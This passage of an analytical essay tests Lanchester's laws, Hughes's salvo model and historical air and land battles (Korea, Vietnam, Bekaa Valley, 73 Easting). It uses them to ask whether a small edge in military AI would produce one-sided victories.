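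Sturdier ships remove much of the instability. If a ship needs two hits to disable it, the ten missiles that get through put only five ships out of action. Hughes considered the weak staying power of modern warships a root cause of unstable results, and advised navies to reconsider it after decades of neglect. Alertness matters just as much. Hughes multiplies a fleet's interceptions by its alertness, so a fleet that can intercept 4 missiles per ship but is only three quarters alert intercepts 3 per ship and loses every ship.

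Numbers help even more in this model than under the square law. Hughes found that a fleet outnumbered two to one breaks even only if each of its ships has twice the striking power, staying power and defensive firepower. Numbers were the most consistently valuable of the attributes Hughes compared.

Real defences would not have the clean threshold that Hughes assumes, where a defence stops every missile until it is saturated and none after that. Suppose instead that each of the 40 missiles has a 5 per cent chance of getting through. On average two get through, and there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one does. Armstrong, in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, adds chance to Hughes's equations and finds that the average number of surviving ships can be a highly misleading guide to the likely outcome. A country might expect to win such a battle comfortably and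 still run a serious risk of losing much of its fleet.

The model is also hard to use for prediction. In *Effects of lethality on naval combat models* (2004), Armstrong quotes Hughes's warning that the results are "very parameter dependent". Hughes describes a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall that tested simple equations against historical naval battles. The equations reproduced the results well when Beall supplied what had happened, including which ships fired, when they opened fire and how often they hit. Without that information, no model could have reproduced the battles, however detailed. To predict whether an AI edge will win a missile battle, a planner needs the same information beforehand, and much of it depends on the enemy.

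### Do real battles follow the laws?

The square law's best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 1945. In 1954, J. H. Engel compared the law with the American casualties and found a reasonable fit. The battle suited the equations unusually well because the Japanese garrison could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements, and most of it fought to the death. Engel also had to estimate the killing rates from the battle itself, which makes a good fit easier to get.

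The square law fits larger collections of battles badly. If it were right, the bigger army would lose fewer soldiers than the smaller one, other things being equal. D. Willard checked this in 1962 against battles fought between 1618 and 1905 and found that the bigger army tended to lose more. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, repeated the calculation for 60 Second World War engagements in Italy, most of them only two or three days long, and got almost the same result. Taken literally within Lanchester's equations, this result would mean that troops become deadlier as they suffer casualties.

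A more sensible reading is that troop numbers explained very little. The correlation in Fain's data was −0.26, so the force ratio accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the loss ratio. When Fain replaced head counts with scores that included terrain, defensive positions, training and morale, the relationship had the expected sign but remained weak. Defenders in fortified positions killed at almost three times the attackers' rate. Fain concluded that tactics had a large effect on the results and that military analysts had not always taken tactics seriously.

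The Dupuy Institute's *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios* (2018) plots 628 battles and finds only a weak relationship between the two ratios. The pattern for 1600 to 1900 also looks much like the pattern for 1904 to 1991. This counts against Lanchester's view that long-range weapons had changed the mathematics of battle. If modern battles had moved from the linear law towards the square law, numbers should have affected the loss ratio more strongly in the later period.

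The analyst Robert Helmbold studied battles since 1600 using an index that compares the fraction of its force that each side lost. The defender's chance of victory rose steadily with this index, so the side that lost the smaller share of its force tended to win, as Lanchester would expect. The ratio of the two forces before battle predicted victory poorly, although it can be a useful predictor when battles are grouped by campaign. The defender's average advantage has stayed practically constant for four centuries, but it varies widely from battle to battle.

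Totals for whole battles leave out much of the detail, so later researchers turned to daily records, which are unusually good for two battles of the Second World War. At Kursk in 1943, Soviet forces stopped a huge German tank offensive, and in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, American and British forces stopped another. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) tried many versions of the equations on both battles, covering the linear law, the square law and a logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. None of the three laws fitted particularly well, and none consistently fitted better than the others.

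*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports how poorly the three laws fit daily losses in two battles. For Kursk, each law accounted for about a tenth of the variation. For the Ardennes, Lucas and Turkes accounted for about three tenths when they combined soldiers, tanks and guns into one score, but under a tenth when they counted soldiers alone. Earlier studies of the Ardennes had disagreed about which law was right. One used ten selected days of the battle and supported the linear law, while Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign and rejected both the linear and the square law.

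*The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (Lucas and Dinges, 2004) got a much better fit by dividing Kursk into phases according to what the troops were doing: German attacks on prepared defences, attacks on hasty defences, defence against counterattacks, and withdrawal. Each of the three laws then accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation, but so did a model that ignored troop numbers and used the average losses in each phase. Who was attacking, and what they were attacking, mattered far more than how many soldiers each side had that day.

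Hartley and Helmbold (1995) ran into the same problem with the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. The data did not fit one continuous square-law battle, but they did fit three separate ones, with a new battle beginning every six or seven days. Three periods with constant daily casualties fit just as well.

One reason for these failures is that Lanchester's equations require the number of effective shooters, but the records give the number of people present, some of whom may not be shooting at anybody. Pincombe and colleagues found that Soviet losses at Kursk correlated closely (0.89) with the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired combined with the number of Soviet troops exposed to it. Yet on most days the amount of ammunition had no relation to the number of German soldiers in the battle.

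Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, reached a similar conclusion from the American Civil War. The ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of troops effectively engaged, so a side that got twice as many soldiers into action as its opponent lost half as many. The square law's equations give the same result at any given moment, if only the soldiers actually fighting are counted. Kirkpatrick concludes that, in practice, getting units into action matters more than having them.

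Commanders also choose how many troops to send, so the historical correlations are not a controlled test. If commanders send more troops where they expect hard fighting, large forces will suffer heavy losses even if the extra troops make each soldier safer. Pincombe and colleagues doubted that this could explain the Kursk results. Hughes adds that firepower on land often wins by forcing the enemy to take cover, which casualty counts don't measure.

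All these studies test the effect of numbers more directly than the effect of quality, since historians can count soldiers but can't easily measure how much better one army's weapons were. If a force's strength doesn't grow with the square of its numbers, a small force with excellent weapons has less to fear from a large one. But the square law is also the reason a small edge between evenly matched forces leads to such unequal losses. It would be inconsistent to reject the law when a country is outnumbered and then rely on it to claim that a 5 per cent edge in AI would let that country destroy an enemy army.

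### Ants on open and broken ground

Ants can be used for controlled experiments on battles, which historians can't run. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023) reports battles between 20 Australian meat ants and increasing numbers of Argentine ants, up to 200. Argentine ants are much smaller and lose every one-to-one fight with meat ants. Some battles took place in bare plastic containers, and others in containers with narrow strips of wood glued to the floor, so that the ants had to fight in lanes.

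Fewer meat ants died in the lanes, where the small ants could attack a large one only a few at a time. On open ground, several could surround it. The researchers had first tested the idea in the video game *Age of Empires II*, as *Ant warfare* (2023) describes. On open ground, a small force of strong knights could beat at most 50 weaker swordsmen. Where water divided the battlefield into narrow passages, nine knights could beat 70.

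The experiment supports Lanchester's distinction between the two ways of fighting, but it doesn't confirm the square law. According to Professional Pest Manager, a trade magazine, the meat ants killed all the Argentine ants in every battle, so the researchers compared the meat ants' losses and never found the point at which greater numbers won. Twenty ants that beat 200 must each be worth more than ten enemies under the linear law, and more than a hundred under the square law. In a 2005 experiment with fire ants, Plowes and Adams did not find the pattern that the square law predicts.

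Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons had already suggested why numbers might matter less among animals. A third or fourth ant may help to kill an opponent, but a tenth can hardly reach it. A strong ant is also harder to kill, so strength helps it defend as well as attack, as staying power does in Chase's equations. Under some of Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's assumptions, strength matters more than numbers even when many ants attack one. Adding more drones might similarly help less and less if they jam each other's signals while competing for the same targets, although nobody has shown how quickly the benefit would shrink.

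### When a small edge tips a battle

The conditions of combat help reconcile the mathematics with the battle records. A small edge produces a rout when both sides aim at individual targets, nearly all their units can fire, and neither side receives reinforcements or can withdraw. Iwo Jima came close to meeting these conditions, but most land battles don't. Cover and blind fire bring a battle closer to the linear law, under which a 20 per cent edge leaves the winner with 17 per cent of its force, compared with 41 per cent under the square law.

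It is especially hard to keep every unit in action. A leader with a 20 per cent edge in quality that brings only 91 units into action against 100 has no advantage left, because 1.2 × 91² is about the same as 100². Chase considered two equal fleets of eight ships. If one ship in one fleet is temporarily masked and can't take part, the other fleet can sink the remaining seven and then the eighth, and still have the equivalent of 3.74 ships. If all eight ships had fought together, the winning fleet would have needed a 28 per cent edge in quality to do as well.

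A small edge seems most likely to tip a battle on the open sea or in the open sky. Hughes argues that the square law suits naval gunnery better than land combat because ships have no trenches or hills to hide behind. However, Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air campaigns did not obey a square law, even though the sky offers no such cover either, and that attack and defence followed different patterns.

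AI could also change the conditions of the fight, which may be worth more than a better weapon. Suppose that 100 drones fight 100, and that at the start each side destroys the other at the same rate. The leader's sensors find individual targets, while the follower can only fire into the areas where it thinks the leader's drones are. As the leader loses drones, the follower's fire becomes less effective because fewer drones are left in those areas to hit by luck, while the leader's aimed fire stays as effective as before. In the equations for this mixed fight, which S. J. Deitchman devised in 1962 to describe guerrilla ambushes, the leader finishes with 50 drones and the follower with none. Under the square law, the leader would need weapons a third better than the follower's to get the same result.

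The follower can prevent that result by hiding its own drones, or by withdrawing once it realises it can't see what is shooting at it. A leader with a small edge should therefore expect the most one-sided results against an enemy that can't withdraw, such as an island garrison or a fleet already within missile range.

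## One-sided results in air combat

In June 1982 Israeli pilots shot down 82 Syrian aircraft over Lebanon in about two days and, by Israel's count, lost none in air combat. Steady attrition can't easily explain this. Under the square law, a force fighting an equally large enemy would need weapons about 41 times as good to shoot down 82 aircraft for each one it lost, and Israel's jets were nowhere near that much better than Syria's.

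### Firing before the enemy knows

Most pilots who lose an air fight do not notice the attacker in time. The *Air to Air Report*, by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, cites a US Air Force review of 112 engagements over Vietnam, in which 80 per cent of the crews who lost their aircraft did not know that an attack was coming. Gerd Barkhorn, a German pilot with 302 victories in the Second World War, estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of his victims suspected nothing.

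Pilots searching by eye can easily miss other aircraft. To see one seven nautical miles away, a pilot has to look straight at it. In a patch of sky 90 degrees wide and 20 degrees high, the chance of doing so is about 1 in 450 per glance. At two nautical miles, peripheral vision begins to help, and the chance of seeing the aircraft rises to about 1 in 5. If the target noticed the attacker and turned, the attacker had to concentrate on aiming and stopped watching for the target's allies. The best pilots therefore attacked once, from behind or above, and left.

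This makes air combat more like a series of ambushes than an exchange of fire. Suppose that whoever detects the other first always wins and takes no return fire. If one side detects first in a fraction p of encounters, then:

loss-exchange ratio = p/(1 − p)

The ratio is 1.5 when p is 60 per cent, 4 when it is 80 per cent and 19 when it is 95 per cent.

Suppose that better AI lets one side's radar detect aircraft 10 per cent farther away. If each side's detection range has a standard deviation of 20 per cent between encounters, the better side detects first about 64 per cent of the time, and its kill ratio is only 1.8. If the standard deviation is just 5 per cent, the better side detects first 92 per cent of the time, and its kill ratio is nearly 12. A small edge can therefore produce very unequal losses, but only if the variation caused by weather, altitude and luck is small compared with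 the edge.

Large air battles tend to be less one-sided, because no pilot can watch every aircraft. *Pitfalls in Fighter Force Planning* (Lambeth, 1985) describes American tests in which loss-exchange ratios between skilled pilots fell rapidly as more aircraft joined, however different the aircraft were. In one exercise, four to six F-15s fought six smaller and much simpler F-5s. The F-15s did slightly better than 1 to 1 overall, and worse than 1 to 1 once the fight closed to short range.

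A few pilots score a large share of the victories. Lambeth gives a rule of thumb that nearly all aces (pilots with at least five victories) come from 5 to 10 per cent of pilots. *A mathematical theory of fame* (2013) counts 5,050 victories for 392 German aces of the First World War. If an AI as good as the best ace were copied into every aircraft, it might therefore seem unbeatable.

But the top scores probably exaggerate differences in skill. *Theory of aces* estimates from victory and casualty records that the "Red Baron", Manfred von Richthofen, who had 80 victories, was most likely only in the top quarter of German fighter pilots in skill. A pilot who wins 95 per cent of fights has about a 1 in 60 chance of winning 80 in a row, so among several hundred such pilots, a few would do it by luck.

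Copying an ordinary veteran might be worth nearly as much. In *Adapting to Disruption*, Angevine (2020) mentions research showing that most combat losses happened in a pilot's first ten missions. Copies of an AI could all start their first mission with the same training, but they would also share the same mistakes.

### How the Korean ratio shrank

Most of the famous loss-exchange ratios began as one side's claims. During the Korean War, the US Far East Air Forces reported that American F-86 Sabres destroyed ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for each Sabre lost. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* collects later estimates by historians. Kenneth Werrell reduced the ratio to 8.2 to 1, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson to 5.8, and Thomas Cleaver to between 1.1 and 1.5. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* page still gives about 8. The Smithsonian curator Michael Hankins calls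 5 or 6 reasonable in Air & Space Magazine's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the Early Jet Age*.

CSBA compares both sides' records for December 1950 to July 1951. American pilots claimed 45 MiGs, but the Soviet units lost 19. Soviet pilots claimed 37 Sabres, but the Americans lost 14. If each side compared its own claims with its own losses, it would have concluded that it was winning comfortably, by 3.2 to 1 for the Americans and 1.9 to 1 for the Soviets. The losses each side recorded give a ratio of 1.4 to 1 in the Americans' favour.

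Most of these pilots believed their claims. A pilot who stopped to watch his target hit the ground risked being shot down himself, badly damaged aircraft often got home, and several pilots could honestly claim the same aircraft. According to Cleaver, by 1952 the US Air Force also accepted gun-camera film as proof of a victory, even if nobody had seen the MiG go down.

However, the lowest estimate for the whole war looks too low. Weapons and Warfare's *North Korean MiG-15 at the Chinese Aviation Museum* reports that Soviet and Chinese sources admit the loss of 533 MiGs to Sabres. The US Air Force lost 224 Sabres from all causes and attributed 110 of these to the enemy. That gives a ratio of 4.8 MiGs lost for each Sabre. Even if MiGs had shot down all 224, the ratio would be 2.4, well above Cleaver's range. These figures leave out North Korean losses, for which no records survive.

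The average also depends heavily on who was flying. Dildy and Thompson put the ratio at 1.4 against two elite Soviet divisions and about 9 against all other MiG units. The aircraft were the same, so most of that difference must have come from the pilots and the circumstances. In 1952, for example, American pilots waited above Chinese airfields to catch MiGs taking off and landing. According to the historian Igor Seidov, two inexperienced Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses that way between January and August.

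### Vietnam and the Topgun school

The air war over North Vietnam came close to a natural experiment on training. In 1965–68 American pilots did far worse than they had expected, and a halt in the bombing then gave both services more than three years to respond. The Navy founded a fighter school, Topgun, where crews practised against small, agile aircraft that flew like MiGs. The Air Force concentrated on better equipment. Angevine gives these results for the end of the first campaign and for the period after large-scale fighting resumed:

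| Service | Late in the first campaign | 1972–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 9 MiGs for 6 aircraft (1.5 to 1) | 24 MiGs for 2 aircraft (12 to 1) |
| Air Force | 27 MiGs for 24 aircraft (1.1 to 1) | 48 MiGs for 24 aircraft (2 to 1) |

Angevine concludes that training was the key difference. Air Force crews interviewed after the war ranked training first among the reasons for the Navy's success. Naval pilots described their MiG encounters as "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good."

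But the services also differed in their missiles and crew experience. The Navy's new version of the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile hit with 23 of 50 shots, while the Air Force's scored 4 times in 31 attempts. The Air Force also brought in less experienced crews because it avoided sending pilots back for a second tour until everyone had served one. Topgun deserves some credit for the Navy's missile results, since its instructors told students to avoid the unreliable radar-guided Sparrow. The Navy scored 23 of its 24 victories with Sidewinders, while the Air Force relied on the Sparrow for 30 of its 48.

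William Sayers, a former US military analyst, rejects the Topgun explanation for the Navy's success in an article for HistoryNet. Navy pilots mostly flew near the coast, where radar ships could warn them of MiGs. Air Force pilots flew in from Thailand with patchy radar cover or none, and MiG-21s came up behind them at supersonic speed, fired once and escaped. In August 1972 the Air Force opened a centre called Teaball, which combined radar with intercepted communications to warn pilots. From then until the end of the war, Air Force fighter patrols shot down 15 MiGs and lost one aircraft, although the service had no equivalent of Topgun.

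The numbers are also small. If the Navy had lost two more fighters in 1972–73, its ratio would have been 6 to 1 instead of 12 to 1. A third of its victories came on one day, 10 May 1972. By Sayers's count, which includes all types of aircraft, the Navy scored 11 victories for 3 losses in the rest of the war, or 3.7 to 1. That is slightly worse than the Air Force's ratio once it had Teaball, which was 26 to 6, or 4.3 to 1.

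Training probably helped, but the Air Force's late recovery suggests warning helped at least as much. AI might improve both without a new aircraft, by giving pilots better simulated opponents and combining scattered radar reports faster. Warning also depends on a working radio link. At least three of the six aircraft the Air Force lost after Teaball opened went down while the system was not working.

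### The Bekaa Valley

Israel's victory in 1982 began with an attack on Syria's surface-to-air missiles in the Bekaa Valley. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) tells the story largely through David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force. Israel first sent in drones to get the Syrians to switch on their radars, and F-4 jets then fired missiles that homed in on the radar signals. Israel destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours.

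The Syrians had ordered their fighters to land so that the missile crews could shoot at anything in the air. About 20 minutes into the attack, they sent the fighters up again. E-2C radar aircraft showed Ivry where the Syrian jets were, while jamming cut the Syrian pilots off from the ground controllers they depended on. Ivry sent in four fighters at a time, partly to avoid friendly fire, and each fight lasted a minute or two. Israel claimed to have shot down about 26 MiGs in the first half hour.

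The pilots had rehearsed the strikes for months against dummy missile sites in the Negev desert. They also had missiles such as the American AIM-9L, which could hit an aircraft from any direction, including head-on. Earlier heat-seeking missiles had to follow a target's hot exhaust from behind.

Israel used all these advantages together, so we can't tell from the battle how much each contributed. But around 1970, before it had the E-2C or the AIM-9L, Israel was already losing only about one aircraft in air combat for every 40 it shot down, according to a British air marshal quoted in the magazine. Pilot skill may therefore account for much of the result in the air. Israel's main difficulty had been surface-to-air missiles. It lost 50 aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 war, amid dense missile and gun defences. Radar, drones and jamming probably helped most by removing that threat.

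The CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984) also attributes Israel's advantage mainly to its people, citing their leadership, training, motivation, command and ability to get more out of weapons. The Syrians blamed their Soviet equipment. Ivry, however, called the absence of losses "mainly luck", because so many aircraft were crowded into so little airspace.

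### AI pilots

AI pilots have beaten human pilots in simulators, but the published tests in real aircraft provide little evidence about who would win a war. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which a program from Heron Systems beat seven other AI pilots and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5 to 0. The fights were one against one at close range with simulated guns. The AI always knew exactly where its opponent was, so the trials did not test the ability to locate an opponent, which decides most air fights. Because a simulated collision harms no one, the AI also took head-on gun shots that safety rules forbid in peacetime training.

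DARPA and the US Air Force moved to a real aircraft in December 2022, when AI first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 AI flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. The test showed that AI could control a real fighter safely in violent manoeuvres. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. The jets fired no weapons, and the Air Force did not say who won.

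Tests in 2025 came closer to modern combat, in which pilots mostly fire at aircraft they can't see. In May and June, the German company Helsing and Sweden's Saab let an AI system called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range fights, including one against a real Gripen. Centaur used the aircraft's radar and signaled the pilot on board when to fire, but the missiles were simulated.

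In November 2025, Turkey's uncrewed Kızılelma jet shot down a jet-powered target drone with a real missile, and Australia's uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat did the same in December. A crewed fighter supplied the MQ-28 with target data, and a radar aircraft also supported it. Neither target could shoot back, so the tests showed that the weapons worked but gave no loss-exchange ratio.

Strong results in such tests may not carry over to combat. Before Vietnam, operational tests predicted a 71 per cent hit rate for the Sparrow missile, but its actual rate in 1965–68 was about 8 per cent. The testers had mostly fired carefully maintained missiles at high-flying drones that did not manoeuvre, and they blamed failures on poor maintenance or mistakes in the test. An AI pilot could likewise do worse in combat than in tests if it trains mainly against opponents that behave as its designers expect.

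### Long-range missiles and networks

Long-range missiles make air combat more one-sided when only one side can use them well. CSBA found that most victories since 1990 came from missiles fired beyond visual range. The winner almost always had better sensors and longer-range weapons, and usually had help from ground radar or a radar aircraft. CSBA also cites a 2005 RAND study of simulated combat, in which pilots more than doubled their loss-exchange ratio when they had data links as well as voice radio. However, CSBA's database contains only 59 victory claims after 1990, and few of those fights were between equals.

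When both sides have good missiles, losses may become more even. A modern short-range missile can turn towards any aircraft the pilot can see, even one behind, and it keeps flying after the aircraft that fired it is hit. CSBA therefore expects short-range fights between capable opponents to end with losses near 1 to 1. Lambeth similarly argued that missiles that can attack from any direction make even a clumsy pilot dangerous.

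Return fire greatly reduces the advantage of an ambush. If one side detects the other first 90 per cent of the time and its victims never fire back, its kill ratio is 9 to 1. If the side under attack launches a missile of its own in half the encounters, and every missile has an even chance of hitting, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1.

On 7 May 2025, Indian and Pakistani jets fought at long range, mostly from their own sides of the border, in a rare recent clash between two modern air forces. Pakistan first said it had shot down five Indian aircraft and later raised the count to six. India admitted losing some but rejected Pakistan's figure and did not give its own. In August, India's air force chief claimed that India had shot down five Pakistani fighters and one larger aircraft, mostly with ground-based missiles. Pakistan denied losing any. US officials told Reuters that Pakistan's Chinese-made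 J-10 fighters had shot down at least two Indian aircraft.

The true ratio therefore remains unknown, as it did for decades after the Korean War. Reuters later reported that Indian pilots had underestimated the range of Pakistan's Chinese PL-15 missiles and believed they were flying beyond it. If so, this mistake may have mattered more than the quality of either side's aircraft.

### Why a high ratio may not win the war

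A loss-exchange ratio for air combat leaves out aircraft destroyed before they can take off, which no pilot, human or AI, can protect. In 1967 Israel opened the Six Day War with a surprise air attack, and Egypt, Jordan and Syria lost around 400 aircraft on the ground and in the air. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers parked at Russian bases with small drones it had smuggled into the country by truck. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed.

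India responded to its losses in the air by attacking bases too. Three days after the air battle, its missiles hit several Pakistani airfields, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

The better side can also run out of missiles. Lambeth guessed in 1985 that American forces in Europe had enough air-to-air missiles for about two days of intense combat. Suppose the better side has 100 fighters that each carry eight missiles, half of which hit. They can shoot down up to 400 aircraft in one mission, enough to destroy an attacking force of 300. If the enemy first destroys 60 of the fighters on the ground, the other 40 can shoot down at most 160 attackers. At least 140 attackers can then bomb the runways the 40 fighters need to land on, even if the fighters haven't lost a dogfight.

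Ground defences also shoot down aircraft. In the first days of the 1973 war, Israel lost aircraft on 4 per cent of its sorties. At that rate, an aircraft has only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 25 missions, regardless of its pilot's skill in air combat.

A country that controls the sky may still not get what it wants from the war. By Sayers's count, the United States shot down 193 aircraft over Vietnam and lost 76 in air combat, but North Vietnam won the war. The CIA judged in 1984 that Israel had been unable to get out of Lebanon with any political advantage, while Syria had strengthened its political position there. According to Ivry, Syria's defence minister also concluded that the next war would be fought with surface-to-surface missiles, and Syria and Iraq began buying Scuds, which let them hit Israel without having to win air battles.

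## What made the 1991 Gulf War one-sided

The 1991 Gulf War is the most common evidence that a technology gap can decide a war on land, and Aschenbrenner uses it to show what a short lead in superintelligence could do. The American-led coalition had much better equipment than Iraq, but its soldiers were also far more skilled, so the war supports this argument only to the extent that equipment explains the result.

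### Six weeks of bombing and 100 hours on the ground

The coalition had about 795,000 troops and began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991. Iraq had 26 divisions of conscript infantry along the border, 9 better army divisions behind them, and 8 divisions of its elite Republican Guard farther back. Estimates of their total strength just before the ground attack range from 183,000 to 547,000 troops (Biddle, *Victory Misunderstood*, 1996).

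The ground attack began on 24 February and lasted 100 hours. US Marines drove straight into Kuwait, while a larger force went around the Iraqi defences through the desert to the west. Many of the conscripts surrendered, but several Guard divisions turned to block the western force and fought. VII Corps, which did most of the fighting against them, destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

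Biddle counts 240 coalition dead. *Situational Awareness* gives 292, and puts Iraqi dead at 20,000 to 50,000. Other estimates of Iraqi dead vary far more. In 1991 the US Defense Intelligence Agency guessed 100,000, with an error of at least 50 per cent, and in 1993 John Heidenrich, one of its former analysts, argued that there could have been as few as 1,500. With 240 coalition dead, the ratio of Iraqi to coalition deaths could be anywhere from 6 to 1 to more than 400 to 1.

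The coalition's losses are a more reliable measure. Fewer than one soldier in 3,000 died, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six Day War of 1967. The best published prewar forecast of coalition losses was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

### The battle of 73 Easting

On the afternoon of 26 February, three companies of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade near 73 Easting, a north–south line on the map. Historians know the battle in unusual detail because researchers interviewed every American participant they could reach and mapped every Iraqi wreck, according to Defense Media Network.

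The Americans had 28 M1A1 tanks and 37 Bradleys, which are lightly armoured fighting vehicles, against 58 Iraqi tanks and 33 similar light vehicles. Blowing sand and rain kept aircraft away. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) reports that crews using ordinary optics could see only 400 to 600 metres, and sometimes as little as 100. The American tanks and Bradleys also had thermal sights, which detect heat and let their crews see 1,500 metres or more.

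One company, Eagle Troop, came under fire from a village, drove around it and found the main Iraqi line. One of its tanks destroyed three vehicles with three shots in under ten seconds. The troop drove through the Iraqi position, and in about 40 minutes its 21 tanks and Bradleys hit 69 armoured vehicles.

Many Iraqi crews were not in their vehicles. After weeks of bombing, they had learned to run for shelters when they heard explosions, and some mistook the first shots for another air raid. Iraqi scouts had warned the troops in the village before being captured by the Americans, according to The National Interest's *10 Lessons from the Battle of 73 Easting* (2016), but apparently no warning reached the main line. In one sector, 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw anyone shoot back.

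The Iraqis did fight, however. Some infantry hid until the Americans had driven past and then fired rockets at them from behind, and after dark the brigade counterattacked in several waves. By the end it had lost 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley, and American fire probably destroyed another.

Steady attrition can't explain this result, just as it can't explain Israel's victories over Lebanon. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles, including three observation vehicles, and under the square law each would have had to be about 95 times as good as an Iraqi one. Most of the Iraqis couldn't see the Americans or weren't ready to shoot.

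### Skill multiplied by technology

Biddle argues that the coalition's technology was so effective because the Iraqis made mistakes it could exploit. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground, but Iraq's Republican Guard parked its tanks on the surface and piled sand around them. The Americans could see these piles on the flat desert from thousands of metres away and aim at them, and their shells passed through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. Thermal sights can't detect a tank hidden below ground level, and enough solid earth stops any tank shell.

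The Republican Guard also laid almost no mines and hardly used its artillery. Its commanders failed to treat silence from their scouts as a warning, though doing so requires no technology.

Neither skill nor technology alone seems enough to explain the result. Britain had much better soldiers than Italy in North Africa in 1941, but its loss rate was at least ten times the coalition's in 1991. The US Marines in 1991 mostly had 1960s tanks without thermal sights, but they lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in California, a highly skilled American force simulating Soviet-built T-72s almost always beat units with M1A1s. That force knew the ground very well, so these exercises probably exaggerate what skill can do in an unfamiliar place.

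Biddle then used Janus, a US Army combat simulation, to refight 73 Easting with different equipment and different mistakes. The table gives the average American losses out of 68 vehicles. "Air supremacy" here means only its indirect effect of keeping many Iraqi crews out of their vehicles.

| Coalition advantages | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights, air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
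| Thermal sights, air supremacy | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| Thermal sights, air supremacy | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights, air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Thermal sights, air supremacy, but a strung-out American formation | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

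Correcting both Iraqi mistakes in the simulation cut Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30 and raised American losses to almost 50. Giving the Iraqis only a warning hardly changed American losses, and giving them only better positions added three. If these effects had simply added up, correcting both mistakes would have raised American losses to about five. Either mistake alone was therefore enough for the Americans to win with few losses. The last row shows that the attacker needed skill too.

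These results call for some caution. Janus gives every crew American levels of skill unless the user changes the setting, so the Iraqis who made neither mistake were in effect American soldiers with Iraqi equipment. Iraq could not have got the same result just by digging better positions. Better positions helped less in the US Army's simulations, though those simulations assumed shallower ones that left the turrets exposed. The simulated Americans also followed the routes they had taken in the real battle, whatever the enemy did, while real commanders might have stopped after losing ten vehicles.

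### The case for air power and sensors

Many people credit the one-sided victory mainly to aircraft. Lewis, in *The Persian Gulf War*, states that "air power won the Gulf War". The historian Thomas Keaney argued that bombing left Iraqi soldiers throughout the region unwilling or unable to fight. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, who put more weight on how well each side understood what was happening, cited prisoners who said two or three more weeks of bombing would have forced their army to withdraw.

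Biddle answered these critics in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Bombing destroyed about 48 per cent of Iraq's tanks but less than 24 per cent of the Republican Guard's, and at least 600 of the surviving tanks fought back but destroyed only 15 coalition tanks. In 1967 Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli ones, which is at least five times as many per tank. Iraqi soldiers had also fought badly during the eight-year war with Iran, when they faced hardly any threat from the air.

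Air power still did more than the count of burnt-out tanks suggests, because it kept crews out of the tanks that survived. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the armoured vehicles it destroyed were empty. This could explain how Marines with old tanks did so well, and so their success isn't evidence against the importance of technology in general.

Christenson and Zirkle concluded that better sensors were a major cause of the American victory. When they gave the Iraqis thermal sights in the same simulated battle, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for each Iraqi one. When the Iraqi vehicles also faced the attack, the Americans lost about 65 of their 67 vehicles. In clear weather, when ordinary optics worked almost as well as thermal sights, losses were nearly equal.

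But each figure is an average of only three runs, and the simulated Iraqi crews again had the skill of American crews. The real Iraqi crews were poor shots. In another battle, at least 76 T-72s firing from very close range hit American tanks no more than 11 times. Biddle suspects that if the Iraqis had had American equipment and used it just as badly, the result would have been much the same. On this view, the coalition needed only modern weapons and a far less skilled enemy, not a technology gap.

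The political scientist Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's skill or its technology alone would have produced a one-sided victory. That may well be true of victory itself, but Biddle was explaining why losses were so extraordinarily low. A coalition that lost ten times as many soldiers, about 2,400, would still have destroyed Iraq's army in Kuwait. Press's lower standard of simply winning is more relevant to whether an AI lead could win a war. However, in the simulation the American attackers lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles to a well-handled defence, a loss few governments would accept.

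### Cover, dispersion and depth

Biddle later extended the argument to all modern land war in the 2004 book *Military Power*. Since the First World War, firepower has been deadly enough to destroy any force that moves in the open. Skilled armies survive by using cover, hiding, and spreading out into small groups, some of which advance while others fire to suppress the enemy. They defend in several lines with reserves behind them, so an attacker who breaks through the first line has to keep fighting while fresh troops arrive.

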